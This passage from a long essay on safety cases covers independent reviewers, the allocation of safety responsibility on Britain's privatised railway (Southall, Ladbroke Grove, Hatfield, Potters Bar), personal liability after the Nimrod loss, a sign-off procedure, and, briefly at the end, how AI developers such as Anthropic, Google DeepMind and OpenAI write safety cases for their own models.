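These are strong arguments for delegating routine findings, such as whether a bracket meets a published strength requirement. A second engineer can easily check those. The arguments are weaker for a new kind of system whose rating depends on how people will behave in an emergency. The manufacturer's knowledge is most valuable in that case, but its interest in a convenient answer is also greatest, and there is no published figure to check the answer against. The regulator should decide the rating itself, using the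 manufacturer's engineers as sources. It needs enough experts to do so, though far fewer than 1,000.

### Steps for appointing a reviewer

For the survey aircraft, the agency could go about it this way:

1. Write down the questions the reviewer must answer and the evidence they must read, including failed tests.
2. Give the choice to someone with no delivery target, such as the safety manager.
3. Ask each candidate to declare all work for the manufacturer, the consultant and the agency in the past three years, and any they are seeking now.
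4. Estimate the effort, set a fee that covers it, and put the money aside.
5. Write the reviewer's right of access into the manufacturer's and consultant's contracts, and require written reasons for any dismissal.
6. Appoint the reviewer while the design can still change, but don't let them design the fixes, since they would later have to judge their own ideas.
7. Have the final report go straight to the chief executive, with a list of changes since the draft.
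8. Arrange for a second reviewer to examine a sample of the hazards.

The third step will often turn up some connection, and rejecting every candidate who has one may leave no competent reviewer. The agency should worry more about work the candidate hopes to get than about a contract that ended years ago.

### Signs of a captured reviewer

An independent reviewer can gradually come to share the client's view of the project. The agency may notice that the reviewer comments only on headings and cross-references and has never asked to see a test record. The reviewer may drop an objection between the draft and the final report without any new evidence, begin to talk about what "we" need to do to get the case accepted, or sell the manufacturer advice on how to answer the review.

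A long run of approvals is weaker evidence of a biased reviewer than it looks. If one case in ten deserves refusal, an honest reviewer would still approve 20 in a row about 12% of the time. Ratings clustered just below the level that requires action are stronger evidence. This pattern exposed auditors in Gujarat, who reported nearly three-quarters of their particulate readings as just below the limit.

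None of these signs proves capture, and a client who has just received bad news may be too quick to see them. Without accusing anyone, the agency can ask another reviewer to assess the two or three deadliest hazards and compare the two reviewers' findings before it accepts the case.

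## Dividing safety responsibility among companies on Britain's privatised railway

A reviewer can read one company's safety case closely and still miss a danger that arises where its work meets another company's. The survey aircraft had such a gap, because the manufacturer relied on regular seal changes while the operator relied on the shroud. Britain's railway had many such gaps from April 1994, when the government split British Rail, the state company that had owned the track and run the trains, into about 100 organisations and began to privatise them.

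### A chain of acceptance

Under the Railways Act 1993, a new company called Railtrack took over the track and signals. Twenty-five companies ran the passenger services, mostly with trains they leased from three others. Railtrack paid contractors to maintain its track, and they hired subcontractors.

Under the safety case regulations of 1994, each train company wrote a safety case, and Railtrack decided whether to accept it. Railtrack wrote its own safety case for the network, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) decided whether to accept it. The maintenance contractors didn't need accepted safety cases of their own, so Railtrack had to show in its case how it would control their work.

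There were sensible reasons for this. Railtrack ran the signal boxes, drew up the timetable and had a contract with every train company, so it was well placed to see whether their plans fitted together. Having a central company also saves a lot of work. If 100 organisations all had to agree their arrangements with one another, there would be 4,950 pairs, compared with 99 if one of them dealt with all the others, although most of the 4,950 pairs would never have had any business together.

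But Railtrack got most of its income from the charges that train companies paid to use its track, so refusing a safety case meant turning away a customer. It could also gain by being too strict. If drivers kept passing a badly placed signal at red, Railtrack could move the signal at its own expense or tell the train companies to train their drivers better at theirs. Railtrack was well placed to insist on the training because it judged the companies' safety cases. A train company that blamed the signal could complain to Railtrack or HSE, but it had no power to accept or reject Railtrack's own case.

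The four best-known accidents of the period give little evidence that Railtrack approved bad safety cases for the sake of the charges. They mostly show people in one company knowing about a danger that people in another company had to deal with.

### Southall, 1997

On 19 September 1997 a Great Western express from Swansea to London passed a red signal at Southall and hit a freight train that was crossing its path, killing seven people. The Automatic Warning System, which sounds a horn in the cab before a caution or stop signal and brakes the train if the driver doesn't respond, was faulty and switched off in the leading cab. Automatic Train Protection, a system Great Western was trying out that could have stopped the train whatever the driver did, was also off.

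Great Western's staff knew the warning system wasn't working. They could have repaired it, or turned the train round so that the cab at the other end was in front. John Uff, the barrister who led the public inquiry, put the driver's failure to respond to two caution signals first among the causes. He also blamed Great Western for its maintenance and its management of the trial system, and Railtrack for having no rule to keep a train with a faulty warning system out of normal service.

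The protection from Railtrack's red signal depended partly on equipment in Great Western's cab. When that equipment failed, the risk rose for everyone else on the line, including the freight train's crew. The rules allowed Great Western to run its train, and Railtrack's signaller was routing the freight train in the normal way. Neither company had made anyone responsible for asking whether both should happen at once.

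### Ladbroke Grove, 1999

In October 1999 Michael Hodder, a Thames Trains driver, passed signal SN109 at red outside Paddington and ran into a Great Western express. Drivers had passed SN109 at red eight times in the previous six years. Railtrack had records of these incidents and could have moved the signal or changed the routes. Hodder had qualified about two weeks earlier, and Thames Trains hadn't singled out SN109 in his training as a signal that other drivers had missed.

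The Independent reported that Lord Cullen, in the first part of his inquiry report, found "a lamentable failure" by Railtrack to respond to two earlier cases of drivers passing signals at red. Railtrack had many groups working on similar problems, which led to confusion. Cullen also found that its staff didn't appreciate how large a part faulty infrastructure could play in these incidents. Railtrack had a financial interest in that view because it would have had to pay for changes to the infrastructure, though its staff may have held the view sincerely. If each incident counts as a driver's mistake, the eight at SN109 look like separate errors by other companies' employees, and nobody has a reason to examine the signal.

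First Great Western, as Great Western was by then called, had already passed the warning to Railtrack in 1998, when its operations and safety director wrote to ask what Railtrack would do about SN109. Better communication alone would therefore not have been enough. The train company had the right to ask, but nobody at Railtrack had to answer by a fixed date or slow the trains until they had an answer.

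Thames Trains had also considered fitting Automatic Train Protection, but a study found that it would cost too much for the benefit. The system needs equipment on both the train and the track, so Thames Trains couldn't have bought it alone, and it would also have protected other companies' passengers. Thames Trains had also removed all the emergency hammers from its carriages, which Cullen said compromised passengers' safety. Putting them back wouldn't have required another company's agreement.

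### Hatfield, 2000

On 17 October 2000 a rail near Hatfield shattered under a London to Leeds express at 117mph, and four people died. The rail had fatigue cracks, which grow as wheels repeatedly load the steel. BBC News' *Firms fined over Hatfield crash* reports that, according to evidence at the later trial, the rail had been listed for repair for 21 months and a backlog of essential work had built up.

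Engineering X's *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield rail crash* quotes the conclusion of HSE's investigation that Balfour Beatty, Railtrack's maintenance contractor, failed to manage the inspection and maintenance of the rail effectively, and that Railtrack failed to manage Balfour Beatty's work effectively.

The companies could have slowed the trains within hours. Replacing the rail was harder, because Railtrack had to close the line, a different contractor had to lay the new rail, and the train companies had to give up services. The Evatt Foundation, in an opinion piece that draws on Ian Jack's book *The Crash that Stopped Britain*, says the replacement was due a month after the crash. It would probably have happened much sooner if Railtrack and the engineers could have agreed on a time during the busy summer. Gerald Corbett, who ran Railtrack, later told MPs that "there is a conflict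 between performance and safety".

Railtrack had to compensate train companies for delays that its track caused, so a speed limit cost it money immediately, while a cracked rail cost it little until it broke. Suppose closing the line for a weekend to repair the rail costs £300,000 and a speed limit costs £5,000 a day. After 60 days, the speed limit has cost as much as the closure, so Railtrack has a good reason to schedule the repair soon. If it never imposes the limit, it can keep postponing the repair at no cost unless the rail breaks.

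The chief executive of the company that ran the train blamed incompetent management "somewhere between Railtrack and the contractor". *Remembering Hatfield*, by the rail industry's safety and standards body, RSSB, says the industry "collectively" failed to act on the warnings it received about the rail. This may well be a fair account, but a hazard log entry for a cracked rail needs to name one person who can slow the trains.

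The division of blame also delayed publication of the lessons. In August 2002, HSE's *Recommendations by the Hatfield Investigation Board* explained that the board couldn't finish its report until it knew whether there would be legal proceedings. Meanwhile, the board had shared its technical findings with the industry's own investigation, and other safety-critical information with the people assessing Railtrack's current safety case. The trade magazine Building reported on the final report in 2006, after the courts had dealt with both companies.

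### Potters Bar, 2002

On 10 May 2002 a train from King's Cross to King's Lynn derailed near Potters Bar at nearly 100mph, killing seven people. It left the track at a set of points, the movable rails that switch trains from one track to another. Stretcher bars hold these rails the right distance apart, and nuts on the bars had come loose or gone missing. Jarvis, Railtrack's maintenance contractor there, had recently inspected the points.

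The evening before, a railway employee travelling as a passenger felt the train lurch over the points and reported it to Railtrack. Jarvis sent a team to look, but the team went to the wrong place because its directions were incomplete. The passenger knew where the lurch was, but the location was lost as the report passed from the passenger to Railtrack and then to Jarvis.

A three-year industry inquiry into the Potters Bar train crash found no conclusive evidence of any one cause. According to Public Finance's *Inquiry finds flawed maintenance most likely cause of Potters Bar train crash* (2005), the inquiry considered flawed maintenance the most likely cause and called sabotage, which Jarvis had suggested, "highly unlikely".

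The rail regulator, ORR, prosecuted Network Rail, the company that replaced Railtrack. In 2011 Network Rail pleaded guilty to failing to provide suitable and sufficient standards, procedures and guidance for installing, maintaining and inspecting adjustable stretcher bars, and the court fined it £3 million. Jarvis's staff had no adequate standard for judging the nuts they could see, and the people responsible for the standard seldom saw the nuts themselves. This only partly excuses Jarvis, because an inspector should be able to recognise a missing nut without a standard.

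### Whether accidents became more common

Four fatal accidents in under five years made privatisation look dangerous. Andrew Evans, a professor of transport risk management at Imperial College London, tested whether it was in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (2007), using data on almost all fatal railway accidents from 1967 to 2003 and the most important non-fatal train accidents. For each main class of accident, he calculated the trend in accidents per train-kilometre from 1967 to 1993, extended it past 1993, and compared it with what happened.

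Dividing by train-kilometres allows for changes in the number of trains. The extended trend is also a demanding comparison, because British Rail's accident rates had been falling in every main class and the privatised railway had to keep improving just to match that trend.

BBC News' *Rail 'safer' after privatisation* (2007) reports that, according to Evans, most types of accident had fallen faster since privatisation than before it. He estimated that about 150 people had probably survived who might have died if the earlier trends had continued. In the same report, the rail analyst Christian Wolmar replied that privatisation had contributed to crashes.

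Both may be right, because Evans counted accidents across the whole railway and Wolmar was talking about the causes of particular ones. The counts are also too small to settle much about causes. Suppose the old trend predicts ten fatal train accidents in a decade, and eight happen:

| True expected number after the break-up | Change from the old trend | Chance of seeing eight or fewer |
|---|---|---|
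| 10 | None | 33% |
| 12 | 20% worse | 16% |
| 15 | 50% worse | 4% |

Eight accidents would be good evidence that the railway had not become 50% more dangerous, but there could easily be eight if it had become 20% more dangerous. The total can also fall while accidents caused by gaps between companies increase. If those gaps caused two of the ten accidents under the old trend and now cause four, while accidents from all other causes fall from eight to four, the total still falls from ten to eight.

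The number of deaths fluctuates even more than the number of accidents, because one severe crash can change a decade's total. Evans (2000), in *Fatal train accidents on Britain's mainline railways*, called Ladbroke Grove by far the most severe accident in Britain to involve modern rolling stock.

The comparison also depends on a guess about what British Rail would have done after 1993. If its progress would have slowed once it had made the easy improvements, the comparison understates how well the private companies did. It overstates their performance if some of their progress came from equipment that British Rail had already ordered.

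The four accidents don't settle the question either. In 1988, when one company still ran everything, a technician's wiring mistake led to a collision at Clapham Junction that killed 35 people. A critic of privatisation has to explain why accidents like that one don't count against the old structure.

In a review for the International Transport Forum, Evans looked at Australia, Canada, the United States, Japan and the European Union as well as Britain. He found few relevant studies and no evidence that restructuring "as carried out" had made railways less safe. Restructuring usually came with new safety rules, so these results can't show what would have happened without them.

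The evidence therefore suggests that privatisation did not make Britain's railway much more dangerous overall. It does not show whether Railtrack should have accepted train companies' safety cases, or whether a different division of work would have saved the people who died at Hatfield. Near misses are more useful for finding a particular gap in safety responsibility, because there are many more of them than fatal accidents. For example, drivers passed signal SN109 at red eight times before anyone died there.

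### Moving the decision and bringing work in-house

At the end of 2000, new regulations transferred responsibility for accepting train companies' safety cases from Railtrack to HSE. This removed Railtrack's conflict of interest, but HSE's inspectors then had to judge many more cases and compare them with each other.

Cullen published the second part of his report in September 2001, and the government accepted all 74 of its recommendations at once, according to Railway Gazette's *Safety regulation to be expanded*. Three bodies then came to share the work, as Turner (2024) describes in *Ladbroke Grove 25 years*. The Rail Safety and Standards Board has set standards since 2003, the Rail Accident Investigation Branch has investigated accidents since 2005, and the railway inspectorate, now part of ORR, regulates.

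Network Rail took over from Railtrack in 2002 and stopped outsourcing routine maintenance, so the people who inspected the rails now worked for the same company as the people who could close the line. Network Rail (2005) said it had doubled in size to about 30,000 employees and replaced its policy of "find and fix" with "predict and prevent".

In February 2007 a train derailed on faulty points at Grayrigg in Cumbria, and one passenger died. Network Rail's own staff had missed an inspection of the track. Accident investigators found that the company had "an incomplete understanding" of how to design, maintain and inspect stretcher bars, according to SHP's *Design flaw and inspection failure caused Grayrigg derailment*. Network Rail pleaded guilty to failing to provide suitable and sufficient standards, procedures, guidance, training, tools and resources for inspecting and maintaining points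 with fixed bars, as the sentencing judge recorded in *Office of Rail Regulation v Network Rail Infrastructure Plc* (Swift, 2012).

That charge is nearly the same as the one for Potters Bar, although a contractor maintained the points there and Network Rail's own employees maintained them at Grayrigg. Taking the work in-house had removed a boundary between companies, but Network Rail still didn't know enough about stretcher bars. It could have missed the inspection just as easily with a contractor doing the work.

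### The 2006 regulations and Great British Railways

In 2006, new regulations replaced safety cases on the main line with safety certificates for train companies and safety authorisations for whoever manages the track. To get either, a company must show that it has an adequate system for managing safety. ORR, which took over railway safety from HSE that year, issues both. The regulations also require companies on the same railway to cooperate to keep it safe, and this duty extends to contractors and others whose work affects safety.

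Before 2006, a train company might have written to Railtrack about an unsafe signal and then treated it as Railtrack's responsibility. A duty to cooperate makes that harder to defend. But two companies can meet repeatedly without deciding which of them will slow the trains, so they still have to divide the work in writing.

Safety responsibility is also still divided between Network Rail and its contractors. In August 2020 a train hit stones that heavy rain had washed onto the track at Carmont in Scotland, and three people died. The contractor Carillion hadn't built a drain beside the line as its designers intended, and Network Rail's arrangements for taking over safety information from the builder hadn't worked. By then Carillion had collapsed, so Network Rail couldn't ask the company what it had changed.

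The government is now reuniting the management of track and trains. Since May 2025 it has been taking over private passenger companies as their contracts end. The Railways Bill, which it introduced that November, provides for a public body called Great British Railways to take on Network Rail's work and run most of the passenger services that ministers are responsible for. Freight companies, some independent passenger operators and many contractors stay outside it.

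Once Great British Railways pays for both moving signals and training drivers, it no longer gains by choosing a remedy because another company would pay for it. But the Bill also creates a new commercial conflict by letting it decide who may use the track, including companies that compete with its own trains. ORR remains the safety regulator, so Great British Railways won't take on Railtrack's former role of judging those companies' safety.

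Reunification may make disagreements harder to see. First Great Western's letter about SN109 passed between two companies, and each had a reason to keep a copy. Inside one organisation, the same complaint could be made in a meeting and never written down. Great British Railways should therefore keep written agreements between its track and train divisions.

### Joining several companies' safety cases

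A system shared by several companies needs one organisation to be responsible for its overall safety case. On a railway, the obvious candidate is the organisation that controls the track and signals. It has to decide whether the companies' own safety cases together show that the whole system is safe, and be able to stop or slow the trains if they don't, but it doesn't have to rewrite those cases. A different organisation should accept both the overall case and the companies' own cases, because one that earns money from the other companies has the same conflict of interest that Railtrack had.

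Each company then lists, in writing, what its case assumes about the others. The companies on a line like the one into Paddington might start with these:

| Assumption | Who relies on it | Who keeps it true | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every express has a working warning system | The track company, when it sends other trains across the line | The train company | The train stays out of service, or runs only under restrictions that the track company has agreed |
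| Drivers can see each signal in time to stop | The train company, when it trains its drivers | The track company | After a second driver passes a signal at red, trains run slower there until both companies have examined it |
| No rail on the line has dangerous cracks | The train company, when it runs at full speed | The track company, using its contractor's inspections | A speed limit starts the same day and stays until the new rail is in place |
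| The nuts on the points are tight | The track company, when it sends trains over the points | The maintenance contractor | The contractor tells the signaller directly, and trains stop using the points |

The company responsible for keeping an assumption true has to sign for it, since otherwise the list only records what other companies hope it will do. A simple way to find gaps is for each company to write its list separately and then compare them. If the track company lists 30 controls it expects of a train company, and the train company's own list of duties contains only 24 of them, nobody at the train company may be carrying out the other six. The companies have to repeat this when a contractor changes, because a new contractor can take over the work without receiving the list.

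Every hazard at a boundary between companies also needs one named person who is responsible for it. For SN109, that could have been the manager of Railtrack's signals outside Paddington, with a budget to move the signal and a deadline for replying to First Great Western. The train companies would still have had to train their drivers. If the named person thinks another company should take over the hazard, they remain responsible until both sign the change. Otherwise, nobody may be responsible for the hazard while the two companies argue about it.

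The log should also record near misses by place, not just by company. If four train companies each have two drivers pass the same signal at red, each company may miss the pattern, but a single log for that signal will show all eight incidents.

If the parties can't agree on a repair, the owner of the whole-system safety case should impose a temporary limit and charge its cost to whoever can carry out the repair. At Hatfield, a speed limit at Railtrack's expense would have protected passengers while the parties argued about dates and given Railtrack a reason to settle the argument.

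## Holding named people responsible for a deficient safety case

Naming one person for each hazard makes it clear who should act, but it also raises the question of what should happen to that person if the safety case turns out to be bad. After the loss of the Nimrod XV230, Haddon-Cave publicly criticised ten people by name. SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review* quotes his test for doing so, which was that their conduct fell "well below" what he could reasonably expect from people of their rank and responsibilities, and that naming them was necessary, fair, proportionate and in the public interest.

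### What happened to the ten

| Who | Main criticism | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems: the chief airworthiness engineer, the task leader, and the flight systems and avionics manager | They ran the work badly and misled the customer about how much was unfinished | No discipline, penalty or charge on public record |
| The ministry's project team: the leader, the head of air vehicle and the safety manager | They didn't check the contractor's work, and rated the fatal hazard as tolerable | The first two, both RAF officers, moved to posts without safety duties, and RAF police investigated them; no charges. Nothing on public record about the safety manager, a civilian |
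| QinetiQ: the task manager and the technical assurance manager | They gave no real independent assurance | Suspended on full pay; the outcome is not on public record |
| The two Chiefs of Defence Logistics from 1999 to 2004 | They presided over cuts and reorganisation that distracted people from safety | No discipline, penalty or charge on public record |

George Baber, the project team's leader, came closest to a trial. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *An RAF officer faces court martial over Nimrod deaths* (2011) reported that military investigators thought they had enough evidence to charge him, and that he could face two years in prison. They had been investigating him and Michael Eagles, the head of air vehicle, since December 2009. Baber was never charged or disciplined, according to Owen's *Silence thwarts justice for Nimrod victims*. The parents of one of the dead men were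 told there was not "a realistic prospect" of convicting him.

The dead man's mother, Trish Knight, wrote in a book that an investigator told her Baber had answered "no comment" to every question and nearly everyone else had refused to give a statement. By her account, BAE Systems' staff had each sent an identical letter saying they didn't wish to help. This is second-hand, but the company replied only that its employees had no legal obligation to take part in the investigation.

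QinetiQ appointed a former High Court judge, Sir Robert Nelson, to examine the criticisms, according to Aviation Week's *More Nimrod Repercussions*. GovCon Wire (2010) reports that the company created the post of Group Safety Director on his recommendation.

The dead men's widows won £15 million in compensation from the ministry. Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to reclaim from BAE Systems what it had spent on both Nimrod safety cases. The ministry agreed in principle and gave the matter to its lawyers. The MAA External Audit Panel recorded no result in 2012, though the subject was outside its remit.

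### Four kinds of responsibility

These outcomes look inconsistent until one separates the kinds of responsibility involved, because each requires someone to prove something different.

| Kind | What someone must prove | How certain they must be |
|---|---|---|
| Public criticism | Whatever the inquiry's chair decides is the test | No fixed standard |
| Professional discipline | A breach of the rules of an employer or professional body | Usually, more likely than not |
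| Civil or regulatory penalty | For damages, that someone owed a duty of care, broke it and caused a loss. For a regulator's penalty, a breach of a set requirement | Usually, more likely than not |
| Criminal liability | Every element of a particular offence | Beyond reasonable doubt |

A review can publicly criticise people whom no court would convict. Haddon-Cave's review was not a public inquiry with statutory powers, as Pennington points out in *Normalisation of Deviance*, so Haddon-Cave could not compel anyone to give evidence. *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings* complains that the people he named had no right of reply. British inquiries usually let people respond to criticisms in draft, but there is no ordinary appeal against the final version.

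Auditors of company accounts have more protection. The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates them, can penalise a firm and a named individual, but only for breaching set requirements, and it must follow a published procedure. The council's *Final Decision Notice* in a case against KPMG and one auditor warns that treating the notice as evidence against anyone else would be unfair, because nobody else was a party to the case.

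Haddon-Cave wanted something similar for safety experts, and recommended a single body to set professional and ethical standards and accredit members. The government rejected this and said it would rather work with existing bodies such as the engineering institutions, which already had ethical standards and specialist safety groups. That would avoid duplication, but an institution can discipline only its own members, and in Britain anyone can call themselves an engineer and write a safety case. A hospital's Clinical Safety Officer, by contrast, can lose their registration as a clinician.

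The ministry did accept a narrower recommendation. People in engineering airworthiness posts from roughly squadron leader upwards must now be chartered engineers, so they have a professional status to lose. There is no public record of any professional body's decision about any of the ten.

Criminal liability is much harder to establish. To convict someone of gross negligence manslaughter in England, prosecutors must prove that the person owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, that there was a serious and obvious risk of death, that the breach caused the death, and that the conduct was bad enough to be criminal. A doctor at Gosport War Memorial Hospital was found guilty of serious professional misconduct over her treatment of patients. Prosecutors still decided in 2010 not to charge her, and Hampshire Constabulary attributed this to the difficulty of proving negligence, causation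 and gross negligence to the criminal standard. A new police investigation began in 2019.

Causation is particularly hard to establish with safety cases because so many people handle them. BAE Systems' staff left the Nimrod's fire hazard open, and they could say that the project team then rated it. The project team could say that it had relied on BAE's analysis.

### The Hatfield trial

Five managers stood trial in 2005 over the Hatfield derailment, three from Railtrack and two from its maintenance contractor, Balfour Beatty. The managers and Balfour Beatty faced charges of manslaughter and of breaking health and safety law. Network Rail, as Railtrack's successor, faced only the health and safety charge, because the manslaughter charge against it had failed before the trial.

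In July the judge directed the jury to acquit the managers and Balfour Beatty of manslaughter. Balfour Beatty then pleaded guilty to the health and safety charge. In September the jury convicted Network Rail of a health and safety offence and cleared all five managers. The judge fined Network Rail £3.5 million and Balfour Beatty £10 million, which the Court of Appeal later cut to £7.5 million.

The companies were easier to convict under health and safety law because prosecutors have to prove only that a company exposed people to a risk, not that its failure killed anyone. The company then has to prove that it did everything reasonably practicable to prevent the risk. In a manslaughter case, prosecutors have to prove both the fault and that it caused the death. At the time, a company could be guilty of manslaughter only if someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind" was personally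 guilty, and in a large company people that senior seldom inspect rails or read hazard logs.

### Corporate manslaughter since 2008

The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 removed the need to find one guilty director. An organisation commits the offence if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of its duty of care. A breach is gross if the conduct falls "far below" what can reasonably be expected, and senior management must have played a substantial part in it. The UK Government first proposed a "senior manager" test, but accepted the advice of two parliamentary committees to find one that better reflected a company's own culpability.

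Courts can impose an unlimited fine, order the organisation to fix the fault and make it publicise its conviction. They can't use the Act to punish an individual, even for helping to commit the offence. An engineer or director can still face a charge of gross negligence manslaughter or a health and safety offence.

The Nimrod families' lawyer considered corporate manslaughter charges against the contractors, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Nimrod families may pursue corporate manslaughter charges*. The families could not use the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 because it came into force in April 2008 and doesn't apply to earlier deaths. Even if it had been in force, its exemption for military operations under threat of attack would probably have protected the ministry for a flight over Afghanistan, but not its contractors.

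### The Boeing pilot

In October 2021 American prosecutors charged the 737 MAX's former chief technical pilot with six counts of fraud. They alleged that he had deceived the FAA about MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both crashes, and so defrauded the airlines that bought the aircraft. A judge dismissed two of the counts. In March 2022 a jury in Texas took less than two hours to acquit him of the other four.

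To convict him, the jury had to find that he had intended to deceive. In a 2016 message, he had written that he "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". This reads like a confession except for the word "unknowingly", which is close to a denial of the offence. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him how much more powerful the software had become, and that he was a scapegoat.

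He was the only person whom prosecutors charged over the crashes. Boeing had settled a fraud conspiracy charge in January 2021 by agreeing to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. Prosecutors later said that Boeing had broken that agreement, but they then made a new one with the company, and a judge dismissed the charge at their request in November 2025. The acquittal was a reasonable answer to the question before the jury. The trial could not have settled who should have made sure that the FAA knew about the software, because several people could fail to do that without committing fraud.

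### Military duty holders

After the Nimrod crash, Britain's armed forces made three levels of aviation duty holder in each service personally answerable for risk to life: the head of the service, a senior operating commander and a commander at unit level. Haddon-Cave also recommended rewriting the letters that pass airworthiness authority down the chain, to make clear that the person who delegates it stays responsible. The auditors found in 2012 that duty holders had received these letters and understood them.

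The RAF had such letters, and therefore personal duties on paper, years before XV230 caught fire. *Airworthiness delegation* reproduces one from the 1990s, in which the RAF's chief engineer ordered a director to take "immediate action" on anything that cast doubt on an aircraft's safety. The more important change is that the duty now falls on commanders who can stop the flying, and that a regulator audits them.

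A duty holder answers personally for a risk, and one who signs carelessly can lose the post or, in a serious case, face a military charge of neglecting a duty, though not every bad decision is a crime. The ministry is part of the Crown, so prosecutors can't charge it under the Health and Safety at Work Act, and HSE can only censure it formally. Prosecutors can charge its contractors, and Martin-Baker, which makes ejection seats, was fined £1.1 million in 2018 over the death of a Red Arrows pilot.

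### The case for personal liability

The argument for making individuals liable has three main premises:

1. Someone who will answer personally for a statement is more likely to check it before signing.
2. Personal liability gives an engineer a reason to refuse that a manager has to respect.
3. It can reach the people who set the deadline as well as those who rushed to meet it.

The first is plausible, but signing doesn't guarantee reading, as QinetiQ's sign-off of the Nimrod case showed. The threatened punishment also has to be likely enough to matter. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a bad rating on the survey aircraft leads to a fatal fire, a 1 in 10 chance that prosecutors then charge the engineer who signed it, and a 1 in 4 chance that a jury convicts. The engineer's risk of conviction is 1 in 4,000, while the pressure from the manager who wants the signature is immediate. If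 the agency instead asks one signatory in ten to explain a rating from the original evidence, the chance of having to answer for it is 400 times higher, and the check doesn't depend on a fatal accident.

The second premise is the strongest. An engineer can more easily tell an impatient manager "I can't sign this, because I would be stating that I had seen a test at 30 degrees of bank" than "I feel uneasy". Having a specific reason helps only if refusing is less dangerous to the engineer's career than signing.

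Current law does little to support the third premise. The Chiefs of Defence Logistics were pursuing a 20% cut in costs over five years, and setting a savings target is not an offence. They faced public criticism but apparently none of the other three kinds of responsibility. The sign-off has to include a statement about the deadline if it is to hold such people responsible.

### Scapegoats and silence

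Personal liability can let an organisation off lightly. Reason (1997), a psychologist who studied industrial accidents, argued that blaming people at the "sharp end" deflects blame from the organisation. It also makes managers feel they have done something. It is hard to judge how much to blame the Nimrod project team's safety manager, because Eagles had handed him the work "wholesale" though he was too inexperienced to manage it. Haddon-Cave criticised both men, and he was right to include Eagles. An organisation investigating itself might have blamed only the safety manager.

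Fear of blame can also make safety cases harder to read. An author who expects a lawyer to read the hazard log has a reason to add caveats, list every trivial hazard and call for further work. In early 2011, some staff at RAF Waddington thought the service had become risk-averse, partly because people feared litigation. By 2016 many said it wasn't risk-averse, although some complained about the time spent on paperwork.

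The most serious objection to holding named people responsible is that they stop talking. Baber admitted at the inquest that his team had made a mistake, and he talked to Haddon-Cave. But when RAF police later questioned him as a suspect, he reportedly said nothing. He was entitled to stay silent, and a good lawyer would probably have advised it, but the families got neither a trial nor a fuller explanation.

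However, naming people doesn't always stop others from reporting errors. RAF staff filed more than 1,000 reports under a new error-reporting system in the year after Haddon-Cave's review, compared with 10 under the old system in 2008, though the new system and its training probably account for much of the increase.

Supporters of a "just culture" want to treat honest errors differently from recklessness, to keep accountability without losing these reports. SKYbrary's *Just Culture* (2026) notes that only a very small proportion of unsafe acts are deliberate. An engineer who misplaces a decimal point in the fuel pipe's leak rate should be able to report the mistake without punishment, and the agency should ask why nobody else noticed. An engineer who hides a failed test of the shroud should expect to lose their job and possibly face prosecution.

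Signing a report without reading it falls between these two. The signatory may believe the aircraft is safe, but knows that the signature implies a check that never took place. This is much easier to prove than a biased judgement, because the agency can ask which test record the person looked at and doesn't need to show that the omission caused a fire. A rule that punishes false statements about what someone read or knew, but not honest mistakes of judgement, would keep most of the benefit of personal liability and do less to encourage silence.

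### A sign-off procedure

For the survey aircraft, each signatory should sign a different statement, limited to what that person can know.

| Who signs | Statement | What they must have read |
|---|---|---|
| The consultant's lead engineer | "This report lists every open hazard and every test I know of, including failures" | The whole case and the test records |
| The independent reviewer | "I have read the documents listed here, and these are my objections" | Everything on the list, including the original evidence for each hazard that could kill |
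| The agency's chief engineer | "The evidence supports the rating of each hazard that could kill" | Those entries, traced back to a test or maintenance record |
| The head of flying | "Crews can keep to these limits, and I will stop flights if they can't" | The summary, the limits and every control that depends on crews or mechanics |
| The programme manager | "I set these dates, and these are the requests for more time that I refused" | Every such request |
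| The chief executive | "I accept the case, knowing these risks and objections" | The summary, the objections and any refusal to sign |

Nobody should sign on behalf of a team, or sign a statement that "appropriate review has taken place", because neither identifies who reviewed the case. A careful reader who needs two minutes a page will take more than 13 hours to read a 400-page case, so the agency shouldn't hold the signing meeting the day after delivery. A signatory who has read only part of the case should be able to sign for that part, but someone else must then read and sign for the rest.

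The chief executive writes an answer beside each objection, with a reason and a date for any action. The objection and the answer stay with the case so the next head of flying can see which risks were disputed.

A refusal to sign needs stronger protection than an objection, because it can stop the programme:

1. The person refusing writes down what they can't confirm and what evidence would change their mind.
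2. The refusal goes to the chief executive and the regulator on the same day, without passing through the programme manager.
3. Nobody signs in that person's place without reading the refusal and answering it in writing.
4. The programme manager has no say in that person's pay, appraisal or next post. If the person works for a contractor, the contract rules out a penalty for an honest refusal.
5. If the chief executive accepts the case anyway, the refusal stays on the front page.

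The third rule prevents a manager from getting someone more junior to sign instead. The second resembles the armed forces' direct line between airworthiness engineers and the regulator, which the auditors found was working in 2012. Military engineers especially need such a line because Britain's whistleblowing law, which protects most workers who report a danger to health or safety, doesn't cover members of the armed forces.

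## When an AI developer writes the case for its own model

The sign-off procedure for the survey aircraft depends on an agency that can refuse the safety case. The developer of an advanced AI model usually has no customer that can do this. The developer designs the model, argues that it is safe, decides whether the argument is good enough, and often uses the model in its own work before anyone outside has seen it.

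### What developers write

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which describe the dangers of its models and explain why it considers them acceptable. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, made these reports a regular requirement in February 2026. Anthropic's staff write them, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the main decisions. The company makes most of each report public and blacks out the rest.

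Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection. When a model reaches one, staff must show before release, in a safety case review, that they have reduced the risk to a manageable level. A 2025 revision extended this requirement to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. A governance body within the company decides whether the case is adequate. The company publishes reports on its tests of major models, but it generally doesn't publish the full safety cases.

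OpenAI adopted the idea later. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good results. The paper called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because the complexity of AI makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines don't cover the use of a finished model.

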